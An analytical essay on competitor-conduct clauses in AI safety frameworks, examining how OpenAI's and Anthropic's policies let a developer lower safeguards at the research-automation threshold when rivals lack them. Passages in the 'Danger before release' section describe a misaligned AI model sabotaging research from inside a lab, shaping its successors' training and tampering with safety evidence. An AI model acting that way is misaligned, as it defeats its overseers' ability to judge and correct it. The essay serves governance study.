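# Competitor-conduct clauses in AI safety frameworks at the research automation threshold

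## Safety frameworks and the research automation threshold

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes which model capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards it commits to having in place when a model reaches them. Several of these policies also contain a competitor-conduct clause, which lets the developer lower or withhold its safeguards when rivals go ahead without comparable ones. Suppose a developer finds that its models are greatly speeding up its own research. Its framework says it should now have security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing those models, but it doesn't. A rival at the same stage is continuing with weaker protections. The developer can stop until it has the security it promised, or it can invoke the clause and continue. Some developers justify building powerful AI by claiming that their doing so makes its arrival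 safer. If this developer is one of them, would invoking the clause contradict its reason for existing, or act on it?

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research. What this commits Anthropic to depends on how it defined the threshold and what requirements it attached to it.

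### From capability to decision

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. Anthropic was the first, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its policy as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer needs filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it without the filters). Anthropic activated safeguards of this kind in May 2025.

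Someone has to decide whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a capability level or asks for deeper testing. A further report describes the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. The committee then recommends deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice under the oversight of a board committee. Outside experts may contribute, but nobody outside the company has to agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision.

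Those judgements have proved harder than the companies expected. Anthropic reports that some of its models clearly approached a threshold, but it was unsure whether they had passed it. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. That policy is easy to follow while the safeguards impose little burden, but when the next set would slow the company down, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to delay applying them.

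### Where each developer draws the line

The research automation threshold is the capability level at which AI does, or greatly speeds up, the work of AI research. Developers worry about it because it may lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and each generation speeds up the next. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that a fully autonomous version of this process "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Developers intend their thresholds to be triggered before this fully autonomous version begins, or at the latest when it begins.

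OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is an agent that performs as a superhuman research scientist. Its lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

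The lagging indicator is easy to recognise but comes very late. At four weeks a generation, a company that waits four months to confirm the trend will have built about four more model generations by then. The leading indicator could give earlier warning, but someone at OpenAI has to decide when a research agent counts as superhuman.

Anthropic has revised its threshold several times. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two levels. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It would reach AI R&D-5 when it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, meaning the combined growth in computing power and in the efficiency with which developers use it. Anthropic quantified this acceleration using past growth rates. From 2018 to 2024, the computing power used for training had grown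 by about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms had contributed a further 2.8 times, and improvements made after the main training run about 3 times. The product is roughly 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its policy, which removed this lower threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the single remaining threshold kept the old definition of AI R&D-5, which was two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year.

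The present test dates from July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. One is replacement: its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is pace, and has several parts:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
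- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

The November determination rested on the words "or expects". Zinner argues for including them because, by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind those results is already finished, and a safety decision based on them will come too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes it.

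Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no measures against it, and sets separate levels for machine learning research. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the most demanding research level covers models that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version merges the research domain with the one for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not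 intend) and adds a category called Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

The same company could therefore be past one developer's threshold and short of another's. Suppose AI tools make a company's models improve three times as fast as they did in 2024, and the 2024 pace was its fastest without such tools. The company is probably over the threshold on Anthropic's test of pace, but well short of Critical on OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold speedup.

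### Two years of progress in one

Doubling the pace of progress is a much bigger change than it sounds, and people easily confuse it with doubling researchers' productivity. Readers pointed out that the wording of version 3.0 could mean either, and Anthropic revised it in April 2026 to clarify that it meant the pace of progress.

If the best model gains 15 points in a normal year on a hypothetical index of AI capability, two years of progress in one means a gain of 30 points. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because these gains multiply, fitting two years of progress into one requires an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

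If AI tools double each researcher's output, computing power still grows threefold, because faster programmers don't speed up the supply of chips. Only the algorithms can improve faster, and they may not improve twice as fast, because researchers who come up with ideas twice as fast still wait for the same machines to test them. The table assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of the effective scaleup, so each ninefold increase adds 15 points. The 40% in the second row is an illustrative assumption.

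| What happens in the year | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Effective scaleup | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 3× | 3× | 9× | 15 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithms improve 40% faster | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 18 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 22.5 |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 30 |

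Even if all the extra productivity turned into better algorithms, the company would make only a year and a half of progress in one year. If computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve at three times their normal speed for the company to meet the test.

There is dispute over how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed among its staff. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from the AI safety research group Redwood Research to the company's figures for its Mythos model, is very sceptical of that estimate. It argues that if "productivity" means that people do their work faster, a speedup of about forty times would yield far more than a doubling. A developer that infers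 its pace of progress from staff productivity will declare the threshold late if it assumes too weak a link between the two.

The July revision also settled how to treat an AI speedup that mostly offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose the easy ideas run out and the index would rise by only 8 points a year without AI, but AI tools bring it back up to 16. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but the test requires twice the best earlier pace of 15, or 30 points a year. Anthropic decided that this case doesn't count, because the slowdown might go on cancelling the speedup. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and concedes that this has proved difficult to put into workable terms. The decision is defensible for a measure of speed, but it means that a company could hand half of its effective research effort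 to AI systems, and become dependent on them, while remaining below the threshold.

### What the developers say they will do there

At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI's table of safeguards requires only security controls that meet its High standard. For biological capabilities at the same level, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and for cybersecurity it adds safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as the point by which its investments in safety research, operations and security should be well advanced, so that they are ready for the Critical level.

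At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this rule is stricter than anything in the other frameworks, but it has two weak points. OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the rule, so the company decides what will end the halt. It also said in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August 2026 it said that it was rewriting it, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 text also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The first model OpenAI designated Critical, in its *Path to Astra* of September 2026, reached that level in cybersecurity,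 not self-improvement.

Anthropic used to set firm requirements for both of its levels. At AI R&D-4, it required its ASL-3 security standard, designed to stop theft by non-state attackers, and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. At AI R&D-5, it required at least a security standard that would stop state-level attackers. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. However, a footnote allowed it to lower the requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent measures.

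Since February 2026 Anthropic has divided its answer in two. It plans some measures whatever other companies do:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system, which keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and artificial
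- systematic assessments of how Claude behaves, including study of the model's internal workings
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounty do
- published Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one external party

The more demanding standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. To meet it, a developer should make a strong argument that no one, even with a leading state's backing, becomes significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. For theft, Anthropic thinks this probably means security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale. The developer should also show that malicious insiders with maximal access could not use the model for catastrophic harm, and that the model is unlikely to cause such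 harm on its own.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to have strong security against states at this threshold. Now it has to research such security and report its progress. Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any protections already in place, but that the affirmative case is no longer a commitment, though parts of it may appear in the Risk Reports. Anthropic still promises to delay development at the threshold in some circumstances, which depend on where its rivals stand.

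Google DeepMind pairs its highest research level with Security Level 4, the highest in its framework, according to iTnews. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced such pairings in the framework's second version, recommending them as "the minimum appropriate level of security the field of frontier AI should apply". It singled out machine learning research for particularly high security. Since September 2025, it has reviewed safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, before large internal deployments of models with advanced research capabilities, as well as before external launches.

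### Danger before release

That last change reflects how this threshold differs from the ones for weapons. A biological weapons threshold is about what an outsider could do with a model. If the developer filters the answers, vets its customers or keeps the model to itself, the outsider gets no help from it unless they steal the weights. A model that does AI research works inside the company, with access to its code and computers, months before any customer sees it.

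Some of the harm could come from the model itself. An AI system that has acquired the wrong goals and does much of a laboratory's work could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the threats it had in mind at AI R&D-4 generally did not depend on stolen weights and instead involved "autonomous internal sabotage". Filters on a public chatbot would not prevent such sabotage. Anthropic now recommends that developers consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence in a safety assessment, since AI may by then be doing much of the analysis.

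People inside the company are also a risk. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product, and Anthropic recommends controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". OpenAI says it set the Critical level because new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system, could emerge faster than its oversight practices could identify and deal with them. Fast AI research would also bring the other thresholds closer, so a laboratory that expected to have two years to prepare for models that can design new pathogens might have only one.

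OpenAI and Anthropic have both extended their frameworks to cover some internal models. OpenAI's covers significant agents that it deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed in public.

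This also changes what a developer gives up by holding back. A developer worried about biological weapons can delay a product and keep using the model in its own laboratory. The developer in the opening example gains little by keeping its model off the market. To hold back, it would have to use the model less in its own research, while its rival kept using a similar one at full speed.

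## OpenAI's clause on rivals without comparable safeguards

OpenAI addressed this situation in April 2025, in a section of its Preparedness Framework headed "Marginal risk". The term means the risk that one developer's action adds to the risk that exists without it. OpenAI reasons that if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, severe harm becomes more likely whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of it. OpenAI could then adjust the level of safeguards it requires, on five conditions:

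- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this
- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's
- it shares information to validate that claim

The rival's system must have High or Critical capability in one of the three categories that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only in the same category. The conditions make sense only if "adjust" means "reduce". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI treats competition as a reason to become more tolerant of dangerous deployments, never less.

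### Confirming that a rival has lapsed

OpenAI would have to show that another developer has a system at the High or Critical level with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's own. It could do this for a released model by buying access, running the tests it runs on its own models, and having its staff try to get past the filters. If the rival's model gave novices working instructions for a known pathogen and OpenAI's model refused, few people would dispute the finding.

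OpenAI can do almost none of this for a research model that a rival uses only internally. It would depend on the rival's publications, on leaks and former employees, or on a government that had inspected both companies. OpenAI also defines High self-improvement by how much a model helps its own researchers compared with how they worked in 2024, so someone would have to work out the equivalent for a company with different staff and tools. Anthropic's statement to investors in November 2026 is about as clear as public evidence of a rival's capability gets, but it refers to Anthropic's threshold, which is a different test.

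Safeguards are even harder to check, because companies have good reasons to keep their security details private. OpenAI doesn't define "rigorously" or "comparable", set a standard of proof or require any outsider to agree. A company that wants to go ahead may too easily conclude that a rival's safeguards are inadequate when it can't see them.

### How far OpenAI could go

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To meet the condition on overall risk, it would have to compare the likely harm if it kept its safeguards with the likely harm if it lowered them, taking the rival's system as given. This is a real requirement because OpenAI claims only that a rival's lapse could limit what OpenAI's own safeguards achieve, and to meet the condition it must judge that a particular lapse has done so.

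OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully" and doesn't specify the period over which it would measure the risk. It also doesn't say whether the assessment must include the effect on other developers. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards, a third company with a similar clause may cite OpenAI as its reason to do the same. An assessment that ignores this effect will understate the risk.

The public acknowledgement could be a single sentence in the report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI doesn't promise to name the rival, publish its evidence or list the safeguards it has dropped. The acknowledgement still matters a good deal for research models, because OpenAI's ordinary disclosures accompany "major deployments" and OpenAI may redact them to protect its intellectual property. If OpenAI weakened the security around an internal system, outsiders might learn of the change only through the acknowledgement.

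The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows weak safeguards if the rival's are weaker. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require monitoring that checks every token (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power this needs at about 20%. If a rival had no such monitoring, OpenAI could check one token in ten and still be more protective. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the comparison should account for capability, though a much stronger model with slightly better safeguards may be more dangerous than the rival's.

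Suppose two developers adopt the same clause but have no shared measure of protection. Each can sincerely conclude that the other's safeguards are weaker, and whenever one reduces its safeguards, the other gains another reason to reduce its own. With a shared measure, they couldn't both invoke the clause against each other, because each would have to be more protective than the other.

With a third, careless developer, safeguards could fall without anyone misjudging anything. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with two careful companies at 8 and the careless one at 2, both careful companies could drop to 3 and stay above the floor set by the careless one. Only the condition on overall risk might stop them, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

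Finally, OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim to be more protective, but it doesn't specify with whom. It could give an auditor confidential access, or it could publish a paragraph, which might prove little, as its existing security commitments show. These consist largely of principles such as layered defences and giving staff no more access than their jobs need. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that nobody can judge a level of security from such principles. He would prefer an external audit, the results of simulated break-ins, or a statement of which attackers OpenAI expects to withstand. Validating a comparison would require such evidence from both companies, and OpenAI can supply only its own.

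### Who would decide

OpenAI does not specify which body would apply the clause, only that "we" would assess the risk. Presumably its ordinary procedure applies, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, since the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but neither has to approve it beforehand.

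A single person could therefore conclude that a rival lacked comparable safeguards, that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add no meaningful risk, and that OpenAI was still more careful than the rival. Outsiders could verify only whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged lowering its safeguards.

Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind people, from "allow" (weakest) to "demand" (strongest). They found that OpenAI requests safety measures but doesn't demand any, and that its chief executive may deploy very dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so". Their point that the framework is only a PDF file applies to any voluntary policy, so it reveals little about this one. Their evidence about the allocation of powers is stronger. The board can reverse a decision, which is a serious check on paper, but OpenAI doesn't oblige it to do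 so, and Coggins and colleagues note that the board's public attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023 failed.

### Developing a system and releasing it

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes a narrower trigger than the framework itself. In the announcement, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework also lets it do so if a rival develops one without releasing it ("develop or release").

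The difference between the announcement and the framework hardly matters for a public chatbot. It matters more if a rival has spent eight months using a powerful research agent in its own laboratory and has no plans to sell it. OpenAI would then have no grounds to adjust anything under the announcement, but it could invoke the framework's clause as soon as it could confirm what the rival was doing.

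The framework is the actual policy, so its wording presumably governs. That wording also fits the danger better, since a model that automates research can cause harm even if only its developer uses it. But it lets OpenAI invoke the clause over a rival's internal system, where OpenAI would have the least evidence. OpenAI must then either apply "rigorously confirm" strictly and seldom invoke the clause in such cases, or accept weaker evidence.

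The announcement also leaves out the duty to share validating information, but it is a little stricter on timing. The framework doesn't specify an order, while in the announcement OpenAI writes that it would "first" confirm the change and acknowledge the adjustment, which suggests that the public would hear before the lower safeguards took effect.

### What the clause could lower at the High level

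At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls, so those are the only safeguards it could reduce. They include strict limits on access to model weights, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock responses to intrusions, and outside audits. Some of these controls slow research, because a research agent is more useful if it can read all the company's code, start training runs and alter the infrastructure without waiting for approval. If a rival has dropped such checks, OpenAI has an incentive to drop them too.

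The case for letting OpenAI lower its security controls when a rival lacks comparable ones is strongest for theft. If a rival at the same stage keeps its weights on a poorly protected network, thieves will probably target that rival, and OpenAI's stronger security does less to keep them from getting the capability. But the same controls also restrain employees and AI agents inside OpenAI, and a rival's weak security doesn't reduce the risk they pose. Stein-Perlman would have liked internal use at this level to trigger safeguards against misaligned models as well. OpenAI's rules for High self-improvement don't include any such safeguards for the clause to lower.

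The clause's restriction to self-improvement gives some protection, because OpenAI requires the same High-standard security for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. A model has only one set of weights, so if it is also High in biology, OpenAI still has to secure it to that standard, whatever it decides about self-improvement.

This protection may not last, though. If a company's security is poor, it is probably poor for the whole model, and a model that can speed up AI research is likely to be good at hacking too. OpenAI could then have grounds to adjust in several categories at once, provided it could confirm those grounds for each category.

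### Whether OpenAI could adjust a halt

At the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards that we require", but it is unclear whether a halt counts as a level of safeguards and so could be adjusted.

The way OpenAI set out its rules gives some support for thinking that the clause can affect the halt. OpenAI lists the halt in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", alongside the security controls for the High level. It also wrote the clause to cover rivals with Critical systems, at a time when it had no Critical safeguards and the halt was its main rule for such models. If the clause can't affect the halt, it's odd that OpenAI mentioned Critical systems at all. Goldman and Kahn (2025) read the policy broadly, writing in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a report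 for Fortune, that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The case against applying the clause to the halt is that the halt covers the period in which OpenAI has no Critical safeguards, so there is no level to raise or lower. In promising to stay more protective than its rival, OpenAI also assumes that it has safeguards to compare. The clause's mention of Critical systems fits this reading, because a rival's Critical system could justify lower safeguards on an OpenAI model that is only High, and the clause could apply to the Critical standard once OpenAI has written one.

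On balance, the text supports the reading that the clause doesn't cover the halt, as do OpenAI's later statements. In a September 2026 blog post reported by Business Today, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that any decision to proceed must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". The post made no exception for a rival that goes first, although it doesn't amend the framework.

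Even so, this interpretation may offer less protection than it seems to. OpenAI ends the halt by specifying safeguards, which taken literally means writing them down. A separate rule then requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but the clause can lower the level of safeguards required.

Suppose OpenAI writes a Critical standard that includes security against a leading state's hackers, which would take a year to build. The next day, it confirms that a rival is running an equivalent system behind ordinary corporate security. OpenAI could resume work with security somewhat better than the rival's but far weaker than its own standard, as long as it judged that this added no meaningful risk and it made the required disclosures.

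OpenAI has also applied the halt less literally than the word suggests. In August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities, it paused the activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That assessment was preliminary, but when OpenAI formally designated the model Critical on 1 September, it described the consequence as stronger safeguards during development and before release. If OpenAI understands "halt" to mean continuing under tighter controls, it has less need for a clause that releases it from a halt.

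### A route without an announcement

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. Before a deployment, its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group must consider how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, it must review other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

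Imagine that OpenAI's filters stop 90% of determined attempts to get help with a cyberattack. The group might decide that 90% was too low if no comparable model were on the market, but sufficient if three rivals offered the same help with weaker filters, since attackers could go elsewhere. In the second case, OpenAI would have accepted weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required, yet on paper it would have met its requirement in full. It would have no adjustment to acknowledge, and it wouldn't have to show that it was more protective than any rival.

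The influence of rivals might still become public, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, though it may summarise or redact that reasoning. As written, the clause's conditions apply only when OpenAI itself decides that it is making an adjustment. One could argue that the group should use the baseline only as context, and that OpenAI must invoke the clause whenever a rival's conduct determines approval or refusal. That would be a sensible rule, but OpenAI doesn't state it.

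This route is narrower than the clause because it covers only other companies' deployments and requires public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI counts internal use of its own agents as a kind of deployment, so a rival's private research system might qualify, but there would be little public evidence about it.

### How critics received the clause

OpenAI's main reason for the clause is that its safeguards have limited effect if other developers have none. In the framework's change log, OpenAI adds that it wants to reinforce "responsible practices across the industry" if another company releases a dangerous system. It presents its promise to stay more protective than that company as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

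Some critics thought the race had already begun. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that it was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Goldman and Kahn quoted the announcement's first sentence on the subject without the conditions that followed, and neither critic's quoted remarks address those conditions. The conditions weaken the charge, but OpenAI could still keep its promise to stay more protective while lowering its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

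Coggins and colleagues also take the clause as support for the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom without outside regulation. This support is fairly weak, because the clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, and a company could expect pressure and still resist it.

Although Stein-Perlman is scathing about OpenAI's safety record, he calls the section good. He doesn't trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals, but he prefers a public promise to do so, with evidence, to no promise. He also thinks the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

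Without a clause, a company that has promised strong security, doesn't have it and won't stop development must either break its policy openly or hide the shortfall, perhaps by deciding that its model hasn't quite reached the threshold. With a clause, it can tell the public about the shortfall and continue within its policy. That is a benefit if the company would have gone ahead anyway, and Stein-Perlman believes the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI in any case. But if the promise would have held the company back, the clause gives it permission to proceed. Much of the disagreement about the clause is over how much the original promise ever restrained the company.

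### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November 2026, so the April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version of the clause. Whether the new version will keep the clause is unknown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on that November date, describes procedures that now require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

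Rewriting the framework could also make the clause unnecessary. OpenAI can change the framework with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by its leadership. It doesn't have to show that a rival lacks comparable safeguards or that the overall risk stays the same, nor does it have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If the new version set a modest standard for Critical self-improvement, OpenAI could meet it without using the clause to adjust its requirements.

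OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, would still apply. It sets out how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, and it contains no provision on rivals' conduct. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and to publish material changes to the document, with its justification for them, within 30 days. But these commitments mainly concern models that OpenAI releases. They cover internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. For a research model that never leaves the company, the Preparedness Framework remains the main public statement of what OpenAI requires of itself.

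## Anthropic's clause, from a footnote to the basis of its policy

Anthropic's policy has had some form of competitor-conduct clause since 2023, beginning with an exception for an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause, in a footnote, to cover any rival that created a serious risk by going ahead with weaker safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the footnote and reorganised the whole policy around the underlying problem of what one company can sensibly promise when it doesn't control the others.

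### From an emergency to a footnote

According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was "a clearly bad actor" that was scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. A competitor with mediocre security would fall far short of that description. The purpose also differed from that of the later versions, because in this example Anthropic would take on more risk to stop somebody else.

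The second version, in footnote 17 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), covered the possibility that another developer would "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world. It required neither a bad actor nor a defensive purpose. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U ..." for regulation that would reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

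OpenAI used the same reasoning six months after Anthropic introduced the footnote, but with stricter conditions. Anthropic didn't promise to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, to stay more protective than the rival or to share its evidence. If a rival seemed to be two months from the threshold and had no plans for better security, Anthropic could also lower its requirements immediately, whereas OpenAI has to wait until the rival has built the system. Anthropic assumed its own contribution to the risk would be small, while OpenAI has to assess whether its adjustment would meaningfully increase the risk.

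Anthropic promised to press for regulation, and OpenAI's clause has no equivalent. The promise followed from what Anthropic wanted its thresholds to achieve. It explained in February 2026 that it had hoped to take its evidence to governments and other companies at each threshold and persuade them to act too. If it lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would be admitting that acting alone had failed, and it would then owe the public an effort to get rules that bound everyone. It didn't specify how much it would spend on that effort or which rules it would ask for.

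Anthropic attached the footnote to its procedure for changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that also receives the company's safety reports). Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. If Anthropic had lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would presumably have done so through a public amendment of this kind. But the board could use the same procedure to amend the policy for any other reason, and the footnote's conditions wouldn't apply to those amendments.

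### What a pause would have meant

The footnote mattered because Anthropic had said it would stop if it couldn't meet its own requirements. It said that if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard before the standard was ready, it would first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the model's weights on an isolated network. If those didn't work, it would delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place and sufficient for that model.

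These steps covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. Anthropic hadn't written a comparable procedure for the higher research threshold, which would require security against state-level attackers, a standard it hadn't defined in any detail. For that threshold, it had only committed generally not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and promised to specify those safeguards before training any model that reached it.

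The pause that critics later accused Anthropic of abandoning was therefore mostly their inference from the general commitment. The inference was fair, because a company that has promised not to train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards has to stop training it if it doesn't have them.

### A lower starting point

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general commitment. It argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe. Anthropic kept its demanding standards as recommendations for the industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

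According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's older policy started from a high level of safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals didn't do the same. They say Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises more only if other companies do more or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose Anthropic reaches the research automation threshold with security that would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, and a rival is in the same position. Under the older policy, Anthropic would have fallen short of the security requirement. To continue, it would have had to cite the rival's position, amend its policy publicly, acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to research better security and report regularly on its progress. Anthropic already complies with these requirements, which apply regardless of the rival's security.

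Because the clause is built into the policy, nobody has to invoke it. Anthropic doesn't have to announce that it is going ahead without security that can withstand state attackers, because doing so no longer departs from its policy. An outsider trying to find when Anthropic relaxed its safeguards at the threshold because of a rival might find only 24 February 2026, when it published the new policy but hadn't yet reached the threshold.

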